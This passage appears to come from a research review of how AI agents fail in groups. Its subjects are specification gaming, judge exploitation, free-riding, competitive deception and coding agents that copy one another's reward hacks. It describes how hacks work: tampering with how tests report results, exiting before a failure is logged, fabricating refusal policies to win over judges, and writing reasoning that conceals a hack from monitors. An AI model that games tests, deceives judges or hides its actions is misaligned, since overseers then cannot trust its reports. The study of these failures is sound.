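Training with a few bad partners may not teach an agent to stop following them either. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent visits ten spheres per episode and that 1% of its training partners are anti-experts. An agent that always follows scores 10 with an expert and −8 with an anti-expert, so it averages 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−8) = 9.82. A selective agent that abandons an anti-expert after the first penalty, and scores 4 in those episodes, averages 9.94. Training that stops within 2% of the best possible return could produce either policy. If every partner after training is an anti-expert, the follower will score −8 per episode and the selective agent 4.

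Experiments that trained agents with varied partners in Overcooked had mixed results for coordination. Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions. In *Developing, Evaluating and Scaling Learning Agents in Multi-Agent Environments* (2022), agents trained this way performed strongly with unfamiliar AI partners and with people. But in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), this method and others that trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 newly generated kitchens. A method that varied both partners and kitchens did better. In *OvercookedV2*, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored below ordinary self-play agents even when paired with copies of themselves, possibly because the training population was small.

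Even a clear success in these experiments would provide little evidence about social proxies. The training partners differed in skill and convention, but they had learned from the same shared reward as the agent, so following them might be inefficient but would seldom work directly against the agent's goal. To discourage blind following, training needs to include partners that the agent loses reward by following.

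Partners are also harder to vary thoroughly than coins, because a partner can behave differently in every state and may adapt to the agent, while a coin varies only in position. The robots in *Adversarial Policies* trained against many older versions of their opponents and still lost to opponents unlike any of them. One could extend the approach of Abdel Sadek and colleagues by having an adversary search for partners that cause high regret, although the regret would probably have to be estimated here too.

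### Copied, triggered and exploited proxies

Some proxy goals are no worse in a group than alone. If 50 CoinRun agents play separate levels, they will all tend to run right, but none will cause another to fail.

An agent that follows its partner can fail because the partner is wrong. If the partner is wrong with probability q and the agent follows a wrong partner with probability f, such failures happen at a rate of qf. In a test with a perfect expert, q is zero, so the test finds none of these failures, whatever f is. If f is close to 1, they happen about as often as the partner is wrong. Fifty such agents following one partner that is wrong 2% of the time will all fail together in about 2% of rounds, even if their developers trained them separately.

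The failure can also spread, because an agent that repeats a wrong route after its partner has gone may mislead the next agent. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose using trained agents as the experts for later generations, which they expect to make each generation better at learning from others. Unless the agents also learn whom to trust, this could pass on mistakes as accurately as skills.

Other agents can make a learned proxy goal lead to bad behaviour even when the goal has nothing to do with them. Shah and colleagues built a grid in which an agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, and it learned to favour shields. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. A second agent would probably help clear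 the monsters sooner, so the failure could appear within the first 25 steps, where a test of one agent would have found little wrong.

Shah and colleagues also describe a larger, hypothetical version of this, in which one system's failure changes conditions that were constant while other systems were training. Those systems then fail in turn, and the failures cascade.

Exploitation requires an opponent that gains from the agent's failure. Such an opponent will look for the conditions that cause the failure and recreate them, so the average failure rate with ordinary partners is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail against this opponent. A weakness that appears in one of a million ordinary games could decide every game against an opponent that has found it. Replacing the partner while keeping everything else fixed can reveal a triggered failure, but finding an exploitable one may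 require training an opponent against the finished agent.

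## What happens when an agent's reward depends on other agents?

In the experiments so far, a new partner changed an agent's surroundings but not the rule that scored the agent. In many systems, other agents also affect the score. Another model may grade the agent's work, a team may share one reward, or the reward may go to whichever agent beats its rivals. Each arrangement gives an agent ways to score well that it would not have alone.

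### Cases from the catalogues

The oldest evidence comes from collections of anecdotes. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its everyday examples, a student who wants credit for good homework may copy another student's, which requires a second agent. Most of the published cases in AI involve one program and a faulty measure, but in a few the gaming depended on other agents.

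*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 class at the University of Texas at Austin whose students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. One entry was an evolved neural network that could choose squares extremely far away. It won many games by opening with such a move, which made its opponents enlarge their stored boards to include the square, run out of memory and crash. Against an opponent that stored only the occupied squares, the same move would have wasted a turn.

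In another of their cases, experimenters evolved programs to reproduce target outputs stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the faulty test then gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers. The peers had not hacked anything, but their scores no longer measured how well they reproduced the targets. The deletion gave the hacking program no lead over the others, so its share would not have grown under the selection formula given earlier.

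In 2019, OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents found flaws in a physics engine while competing. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and to lock the ramps that seekers climbed to get in. The seekers then learned to get on top of a box and ride it to the shelter, which was worth learning only because the hiders had blocked the easier routes. Riding worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along while standing on a box. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

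These collections show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 and published 32, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. Victoria Krakovna compiled *Specification gaming examples in AI* from several scattered lists, and according to the Alignment Forum copy, new submissions followed some publicity. People send in what surprised them, and nobody counted the experiments in which nothing odd happened. Multi-agent cases may be scarce in the lists simply because few contributors ran multi-agent experiments.

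### Manheim's five types of failure

Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, tried to classify the failures that can occur when several agents each optimise a metric that only approximates their goal. He defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could have done well harms its own outcome because of what other agents do. Two of his five types of failure can occur without a hostile agent.

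The first is accidental steering, in which agents together push a system into a state that none of them anticipated. In one of Manheim's models, each agent i sees and raises only its own quantity, x_i. Every agent's goal is worth a + Σx_i if the total is at most a threshold T, and a − Σx_i if it is higher. Suppose T is 10. If three agents each raise their quantity to 3, the total is 9 and each agent gets a + 9. If a fourth agent does the same, the total rises to 12 and every agent gets a − 12, although each agent's own metric is still 3. Manheim's real-world example is two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

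A coordination failure occurs when agents with compatible goals hinder each other. For example, research groups may all benefit from one another's work, but if they compete for a fixed pool of grants, they put effort into applications instead of research.

The other three types involve an opponent. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent looks for situations that the victim's model handles badly. For example, traders may make real trades to provoke others into buying or selling, then profit from the price change. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent gives the victim false evidence or hides true evidence, as with fake reviews in a rating system. In goal co-option, the opponent controls something the victim runs on or relies on. For example, an attacker who can alter a few labels in a classifier's training data can make the classifier much less accurate.

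Several of these examples come from human institutions, and the models are deliberately simple, so the taxonomy lists failures to look for but does not show how common they are. Manheim says it mostly leaves out indirect manipulation and agents that coordinate to manipulate a system. His definition of failure also leaves out agents that deceive their judge or live off their team's work, because such agents may do very well by their own measure and only their designers would call that a failure.

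### A judge that the author learns to please

Suppose one model writes drafts and another, the judge, scores them. The judge gives slightly higher scores to drafts with more of some feature that does not improve them, such as a confident tone. The writer keeps what scored well, and after several rounds the score has risen more than the quality. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes learning this by training on the scores, which changes the writer's weights, from learning it by reading earlier drafts and the feedback on them, which changes only its context. The result in the second case is called in-context reward hacking.

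*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated in-context reward hacking with college application essays. The same model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, played both author and judge under different instructions. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 using a rubric and wrote comments, then the author revised the essay. This loop ran five times. Three people scored each version with the same rubric, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round.

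To check whether GPT-3.5 was simply a lenient grader, Pan and colleagues had it score each essay without the preceding dialogue, and those scores stayed close to the human ones. They also varied whether each role saw one or three earlier rounds. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was clear when both roles saw the same number of rounds, and larger when that number was three. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. That is plausible, but each setting had only 23 essays, so the experiment could have missed a moderate gap. They also never paired different models.

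Jane Pan and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Alexander Pan and others, in which a model rewrote tweets for more engagement and the tweets became more toxic. Toxicity was a second objective that the score did not cover, whereas in the essay experiment the judge and the humans disagreed about the scored objective itself. *Honesty to Subterfuge*, also from 2024, found that GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models gamed specifications after reflecting repeatedly on their attempts in context, without training on gameable tasks.

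The gap was smaller with GPT-4, which suggested that stronger judges might be harder to fool. A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a reference judge. They trained smaller judges to match its scores, then trained author models against the smaller judges. When the smaller judges scored immediately, the scores they gave the author models kept rising while the reference judge's scores began to fall. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the author models ended up with very high scores from the reference judge too.

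Those author models had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly violated, and add an assessment saying the refusal was appropriate; their writing had not improved. Using this strategy, an author built on the small model Llama-3.1-8B beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training, although it comes from the same company as the reference judge. The reference judge's instructions already included a rule against outputs meant to manipulate the score.

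A second model is therefore not necessarily an independent check, as the results from Kohli's panel of nine judges also suggest. A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is also not a reliable guide to how an author trained on its scores will behave. Fine-tuned judges that reasoned had similar accuracy to those that did not, but training against the two kinds produced very different authors. Model reviewers can still be useful, and code reviewers can slow the spread of a hack, but a judge needs to be tested against an author that has trained on its scores.

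If the judge is also learning, its score can stop measuring quality at all. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) warns that a judge from the same model family as the model it scores can drift along with it. One remedy is to train the judge on a signal that doesn't come from a model's judgement, such as the output of a formal proof checker.

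A judge's preference can also spread to models the judge never scored. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) recounts OpenAI's explanation of why several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" persona, and it happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. The models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used those models' outputs to fine-tune new ones. A harmful preference, such as one for unsupported claims, could spread in the same way.

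### A reward that the whole team shares

Suppose two agents each receive a reward of 1 whenever their team solves a task, and that the first agent solves 80% of the tasks alone, while the team solves 85% if both agents work. Training makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever it did in rounds that scored above average. If the second agent does nothing and the first succeeds, training reinforces the second agent's idleness as much as the first agent's work.

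Working still earns the second agent slightly more on average, but the difference is hard to detect. It takes about 460 rounds of each behaviour before a difference of 0.05 is twice its standard error. If working also lowers the second agent's reward by 0.06, perhaps through a penalty on long outputs, that agent earns 0.80 by idling and 0.79 by working. Yet its work would have raised each agent's reward by 0.05 before the penalty, and the combined gain of 0.10 is larger than the penalty. This is free-riding, and a test of either agent alone would not show it because there would be no other agent's work to rely on.

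*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) reports such "lazy agents" among language models that reason together. It traces them to the loss function of a version of GRPO, a common training method that compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same task. The proposed remedy, which includes an estimate of how much each agent influenced what followed, reduced the laziness. So an agent can become lazy because of how the training method assigns credit, without reasoning about its own interests.

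Another remedy is to give each agent a score of its own. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) uses

r_i = α r_team + r_i^local,

where r_team is the team's reward, r_i^local depends on agent i's role, and α sets the weight of the team's reward. If one agent writes code and another writes tests, the team's reward is the share of trusted tests that the code passes. A role-specific score makes idleness more expensive, but it also gives the agent another measure to exploit. The survey of orchestration traces describes a lead agent that earns a bonus for running sub-agents in parallel and therefore creates sub-agents that do no useful work.

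*Everyone Contributes!* (2025) penalises all the agents if the task fails, adds a bonus for cooperation, and derives an equilibrium in which every agent contributes. However, it assumes that a language model must contribute something, whereas a person could make no effort, so the result depends partly on assuming that the problem doesn't arise.

A shared reward does not always lead to free-riding. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of up to nine agents, made up of a chief executive and the specialists it hired, without estimating any agent's individual contribution. The teams' average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training. The share of runs in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%, although nothing rewarded reviewing directly. All the agents used the same weights, which may have helped because training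 could not make one model diligent and another idle, though a particular role could still have become idle.

The shared reward may also have made agents less likely to report harmful actions to people outside the team. Zarov and colleagues tested whether agents would join in such actions and whether they would report them. The agents almost always refused to join in, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a doctored safety report declined at every stage of training. But in two of the three scenarios, a takeover and a cyberattack, they reported to humans less often as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect this was because training never rewarded outside reports, but they did not test that explanation. If they are right, measuring only refusals would miss the decline in reporting.

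### Competition for an audience

When agents compete, the first to exploit a flaw in the measure gains the most from it. Suppose two honest sellers each win half the customers, but a seller who makes an unsupported claim wins 56% of them against an honest rival. The first seller to make the claim gains six percentage points. The other can recover them by making the claim too. Each seller then wins half the customers, as before, but every customer now reads an unsupported claim, and a seller who drops the claim while the other keeps it loses customers.

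El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over a simulated audience with sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 characters, some of them from films. Each character read two messages about the same item, gave its thoughts and picked one.

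El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model on the message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict the audience's thoughts. GPT-4o then checked the sales messages for misrepresentation, and the election and social media messages for "disinformation", meaning numbers or other quantitative claims that the source did not contain. The table gives the results for text feedback. Its last column comes from a second experiment, in which the characters had only an age, sex, education, income and urban or rural home.

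| Task and model | Win rate against untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% | +40% | +6% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% | +27% | +8% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% | +26% | +2% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% | +189% | +77% |
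| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% | −29% | −3% |

The largest rise was in Qwen's social media posts. In one example, the source article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. Populist language in the campaign statements increased from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama. It also rose with the second audience. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour rose with the first audience but fell slightly on average with the second.

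Many of the other changes are small. Llama's extra misrepresentation in sales amounts to about three pitches in 1,024. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times, but this measures how consistently GPT-4o grades, not how much the results would vary if they retrained the models. The untrained models give some idea of the noise. Before training on either audience, the share of Llama's posts with unsupported numbers was 7.8% in one experiment and 5.9% in the other, and Qwen's was 1.7% and 2.7%. Most of the changes in the table are comparable in size to these differences.

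The paper's headline figures also need care because they combine results from different training methods or models. Its abstract links a 6.3% increase in sales to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales figure comes from rejection fine-tuning and the deception figure from text feedback. Under rejection fine-tuning, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation.

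The gain in persuasiveness is better established. People who compared pitches from the trained and untrained Llama preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. The significance test treated these choices as independent, although they came from 38 people judging 49 products, so it overstates the certainty somewhat. The test also did not measure whether misrepresentation made the pitches persuasive.

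The experiment also does not isolate competition. Its audience could not check any facts, so training a model to please that audience might have encouraged fabrication even without a rival. To separate these effects, El and Zou would have needed to train a model on ratings of single messages. They would also have needed to train another on randomly chosen messages to find out how much any further training changes the results. They acknowledge that real users may know more and punish fabrication, but they point out that a simulated audience may be quite realistic if AI assistants do people's shopping.

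No independent replication seems to have appeared, but related experiments have had similar results. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed in a text-based bidding game, revising their strategies as they played, and became more deceptive without being told to deceive. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found strategic deception among bargaining agents, including some fine-tuned for the task. Both used simulations, and *Evolving Deception* relied on language models to identify the deception.

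If competition does have this effect, when an agent is tested matters more than whether it is tested alone. El and Zou's checks examined one model's messages at a time and could still detect what training had changed, because the change was in the weights. The same checks would have missed that change if they had been run only before training.

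## Do coding agents copy each other's reward hacks?

El and Zou's models changed through training, but an agent may also pick up a bad strategy just by reading another agent's work. The best evidence for this comes from coding agents, because a program that passes a flawed test without solving the task is fairly easy to recognise. Distinguishing copying from ordinary hacking requires knowing how often these agents hack alone.

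### How often coding agents hack alone

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives models coding tasks that they cannot pass honestly, so a model's cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes. On most coding benchmarks, someone has to read the code to find out whether a pass was honest. The paper altered the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written description, and told the models to follow the description. With one expected answer changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of 349 tasks that involved repairing real software, but on only 2.9% of 103 short competition problems.

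The wording of the instructions greatly affected how often models cheated. On competition problems with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when stricter instructions told it to stop and explain any flawed test. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, the option of handing the problem to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A cheating rate therefore depends on the instructions and tasks as well as the model. These rates come from 2025 models and probably overstate hacking in everyday work, where many tasks have an honest solution.

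METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's newer model GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, but it did not publish a percentage. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task disallows. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

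METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. The estimate is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust, and notes that its prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

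A third way to count reward hacks is to have another model read the transcripts. MIRI cites a June 2026 audit by Cursor, the coding-tool company, in which a model judged that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known fix instead of deriving one in 63% of its successful solutions on one benchmark. This figure is not comparable with the one from Zhong and colleagues, which is a share of all tasks. None of these studies gave the tested model another agent's hack to read.

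### Showing hacked code to other agents

To produce agents that hack, Hu and colleagues first trained four small open models on about 47,000 invented documents each, a method called synthetic document finetuning. The documents mention certain hacks and call them misaligned. After some ordinary instruction training, the models practised on 1,461 hard programming problems and were rewarded mainly for passing an automatic test that could be tricked. The instructions did not mention hacking, but all four models learned to do it.

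Two of these models became the source agents. One, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mostly interfered with how the test program reported its results. The other, built on Gemma-3-12B, mostly made the test program stop before it could record a failure. The Gemma model's written reasoning did not reveal the hack in any of the cases the experimenters audited, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed the hack in those cases.

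A submission counted as a confirmed hack if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the ordinary test, and failed a stricter one that ran the solution separately and compared its answers directly. Hu and colleagues inspected 400 submissions labelled as hacks and agreed with every label. That check could not reveal hacks the definition misses, such as the written-in answers mentioned earlier and tricks in submissions that also solve the task. The rates below may therefore understate copying.

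The experimenters tested fourteen models as target agents, including several leading commercial ones, and had not trained any of them to hack. Each target saw three, five or ten of a source agent's submissions before it wrote its own code. These submissions were for other tasks, and a heading stated that each had passed the automatic grader. The prompt did not forbid hacking. The experimenters used 163 tasks and ran each condition three times.

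With ten examples from the Qwen source, Claude Opus 4.7 produced confirmed hacks in 85% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, Claude Opus 5 in 17% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. Increasing the number of examples from three to ten raised Opus 4.7's rate from 52% to 85%, but Opus 5's only from 15% to 17%. Six of the eight open models stayed at about 1% or less with either source and any number of examples.

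Targets copied the Gemma source's trick much less often, at most 19% of the time with ten examples. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Qwen source's trick looks like ordinary testing code that a team might reuse, while the Gemma source's, a bare command to stop the program, has no obvious connection to the task. If so, whether an agent copies a hack depends partly on how legitimate it looks.

Several comparisons indicate that the hacked examples caused the copying, however the source had come to write them. Two Gemini models never produced a confirmed hack when all five of their examples were honest. Sources trained with only the invented documents, or only the reinforcement learning, led to hacks in at most about 2% of any target's submissions. The experimenters also tried instructing sources to hack instead of training them. The instructed Gemma source hacked about as often as the trained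 one, and targets copied it at similar rates. The instructed Qwen source rarely produced a working hack, and targets seldom copied it.

### Feedback, shared memory and plans

A model that rarely copied hacks on its first attempt could still copy them after failing. In another experiment, a target whose first submission failed received the error output and could try again for up to eight rounds, with the source's examples still in its context. GPT-5.5 hacked in 25% of these episodes when it had seen ten examples from the Qwen source, but in only 4% with examples from the Gemma source, so repeated failure alone probably does not explain the hacking.

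Agents also copied hacks from a shared memory. The source and the target each solved the same new task. The experimenters then added both submissions and their test results to a record that the target could consult in later rounds. After twelve rounds, the average rates were mostly lower than in the one-step test. One likely reason is that the record started empty and later included the target's own work.

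The written plans are the most surprising case, because the source agents had been trained only to write code. Hu and colleagues asked the Qwen source to write plans and told coders to implement them. 72% of the plans included instructions to hack, nearly always stated openly. With plans from a Qwen model without the source's training, no coder produced a confirmed hack on a single attempt.

The table gives rates for the Qwen source through each channel, using ten examples where the target read code. The second column covers only tasks on which the target's first submission failed. The last column covers a single attempt at each plan.

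| Target | Code, first attempt | Code, after feedback | Shared memory | Written plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 17.9% | 28.7% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76.7% | 36.7% | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9% | 8.7% | 16.0% | 10.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4% | 44.4% | 11.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.4% | 59.9% | 5.7% | 3.1% |
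| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 19.2% | 0.4% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 24.9% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 16.0% |

Opus 4.7's rate after feedback looks low because most of its first submissions had already passed by hacking, so that column excludes them. Neither model in the bottom two rows copied a hack from ten examples of code, but both had among the highest hacking rates of any model in the table when a plan told them to hack. When the planner could revise its plan after each failure, their rates rose to 37% and 41%. These models may have been following instructions more than imitating another agent. Either way, how readily a model picks up hacks from one source, such as example code, is a poor guide to how readily it picks them up from another, such as a plan.

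### Agents that must not cheat

The targets in these experiments were not told to avoid hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told every agent not to hack and still found copying. The paper reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design, main outcome and analysis in advance. An agent here is one model session that submitted work, counted once per round. About 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

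The tasks were competition problems from ImpossibleBench in which one visible test expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write code for particular test inputs, but let them stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent that followed these rules could therefore fail the faulty test or report it, but could not pass it. A program flagged likely cheats, and language models then checked the flagged cases without information about which condition each agent was in.

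In Vaid's experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of their submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of the lone agents given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given it. Being in a team therefore made little difference before there were submissions to read.

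In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This comparison exaggerates the effect of seeing a cheat. Teammates worked on the same problem, so agents who saw a cheat tended to have problems where cheating was more tempting. A later experiment avoided this by planting the cheats in the record. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

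GPT-4.1 cheated least of the three models when no example of an accepted cheat was in view, but it cheated more than Terra when there was one. Ranking the models by their rates without an example would therefore not have identified the model that cheated least with one.

### Permission or method?

An accepted cheat may influence an agent by giving it permission, because it shows that the system tolerates something the rules forbid. Or it may supply a method, by showing the agent code that passes when every honest solution fails. Vaid favours the first explanation but acknowledges that both fit some of the results.

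Four conditions for GPT-5.6 Luna help to separate the two.

| | No cheat in view | Teammate's cheat in view |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of acceptance | 4 of 68 cheated (6%) | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| Acceptance mentioned | 30 of 68 (44%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

The example and the mention of acceptance each had a large effect on its own. The odds of cheating, meaning the number of agents that cheated for each one that did not, were about 29 times higher with the example alone and 13 times higher with the mention of acceptance alone. If the two effects were independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 364. The observed figure is 432, but it is based on only three agents that did not cheat. The comparison is also rough because the four conditions come from three experiments with slightly different sets of problems.

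Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat labelled "accepted" than the same cheat labelled "rejected". This doesn't settle whether they took the label as permission to cheat, because the instructions defined accepted code as code that passes the visible tests, so the label also implied that the cheat worked. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". They could run the tests themselves, and may have found that it worked.

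A better test added a line to the accepted record stating that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate. The method still worked but was no longer permitted. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so withdrawing permission stopped more than a quarter of the agents that would have copied, but most agents still cheated.

The case that examples work by supplying a method also needs qualifying. The agents could see the faulty test, and 44% of them cheated after reading one sentence about acceptance, without an example, so many already knew how. For them, the example may mainly have brought the option to mind. Its presentation also mattered. All 84 agents copied a cheat that Vaid presented as a teammate's, but only 72 of 84 copied the identical code when it appeared as their own earlier attempt. In another comparison, 48 of 84 copied a cheat written by an agent, but only 11 of 84 copied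 one written by the experimenters. If agents needed only a working method, these differences should have been small.

Agents may also have used the record to work out what the task required. When Vaid added a note to the record saying that the visible test was known to be wrong, GPT-4.1's copying rate dropped from 86% to 44% and Terra's from 61% to 32%. Luna's dropped less, from 95% to 81%. The record still showed the method and that it had been accepted, so perhaps some agents had taken a teammate's success as a sign that the strange expected answer was correct.

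Vaid's other evidence that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission is weaker. Agents often cited the earlier acceptance in their reasoning, but a model's written reasoning can omit the real causes of its behaviour. Vaid also measured a pattern of activity in Llama-3.1-8B associated with being told that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and most of the increase occurred without any label.

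One experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that marking a hack as passing has little effect when an honest solution has also passed. A model wrote the team's final answer after receiving four candidate solutions, one of them from a hacking source, and a note of which had passed the test. When none of the honest coders had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 delivered a confirmed hack 23% of the time if the hacking source was Qwen and 43% if it was Gemma. When at least one honest coder had passed, no model delivered a confirmed hack more than 1% of the time, although the hacked candidate was still marked as passing. The tasks without an honest pass were presumably harder, but the pattern fits Vaid's finding that agents cheated somewhat more after seeing six honest teammates fail (14%, against 0% with an empty record).

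Together, these results point to both explanations. Agents copy mainly when honest work has failed or cannot succeed, and signs of approval then overcome much of the remaining reluctance. Removing the approval would reduce copying, but much of it would remain.

### Why the studies rank models differently

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, while every OpenAI model Vaid tested copied cheats. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, however, Claude Opus 4.7 was among the most frequent copiers, and GPT-5.5 rarely or never copied. No target model appears in both studies, so the results do not contradict each other, but they do rule out any simple ranking of developers.

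Differences in capability could explain some of the low rates. A 7-billion-parameter model may fail to understand or reproduce a trick that a larger one can use, while a model that programs well has less need to hack. Suppose two models each hack on half the tasks they cannot solve. If one solves 95% of tasks honestly and the other solves 40%, the first will hack on 2.5% of tasks and the second on 30%, even though they are equally willing to hack. This may partly explain GPT-5.5's low first-attempt rate, since it hacked much more often on the tasks it had initially failed. Capability cannot explain Opus 5.5's result, because no honest solution could pass Vaid's tests and the model evidently understood the problem well enough to report it.

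Tests of single agents do not show a consistent relationship between capability and reward hacking. According to MIRI's overview, Cursor found that more capable models generally hack more, except for the GPT models. Zhong and colleagues found the same except for the Claude models, and a third benchmark found the opposite.

Alignment training is a more plausible explanation for Opus 5.5. It also fits the fall from 85% for Opus 4.7 to 17% for Opus 5 on identical tasks. But Vaid's agents had an explicit prohibition and a way to abort, while the targets in the other study had neither. Opus 5.5 might have copied some hacks if nobody had told it not to.

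The kind of hack may matter as much as the model. In ImpossibleBench, when one expected answer was wrong, OpenAI's models mostly cheated by writing code for the particular test input, while Claude models mostly changed the tests. Vaid's tasks also had one wrong answer and encouraged the first kind of cheat. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the Qwen source's trick resembles the second kind because it interferes with the testing itself, and answers written for known inputs did not count as confirmed hacks. A model that prefers to write answers for known inputs would appear honest in those experiments but dishonest in Vaid's. The evidence on these preferences comes from 2025 models, and nobody has tested whether they explain the different rankings.

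Both studies are preprints and used only programming tasks, where an automatic test gives agents an unusually clear target. To find out why the models differ, researchers would need to run the same models through both designs, with and without the rule against cheating, and count every kind of hack in each. This experiment would still cover only the first time a hack is copied. Whether the hack then dies out or spreads further also depends on who reads the copier's work, how much honest work they see beside it, and whether a reviewer or a warning reaches them first.

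## When does a copied hack keep spreading, and what slows it?

An agent that copies a hack can pass it on, so the hack may outlast the agent that introduced it. To test this, Hu and colleagues built chains of six coding agents running the same model. The first agent read code from a source agent trained to hack. Each later agent read three, five or ten submissions that the agent just before it had written for other tasks. All of these submissions had passed the flawed test, and the experimenters did not remove any hacks from them.

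On the full set of 163 tasks, hacks generally became rarer along the chain because the agents' honest solutions diluted them. Hu and colleagues then made a harder set for each model from the tasks it had solved in at most four of eight attempts without a hacking source. On these tasks, the Qwen source's hack stayed common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, and became rarer but survived in several others. The Gemma source's hack persisted in chains of Claude Opus 5. It became much more common in chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro, however many examples each agent read.

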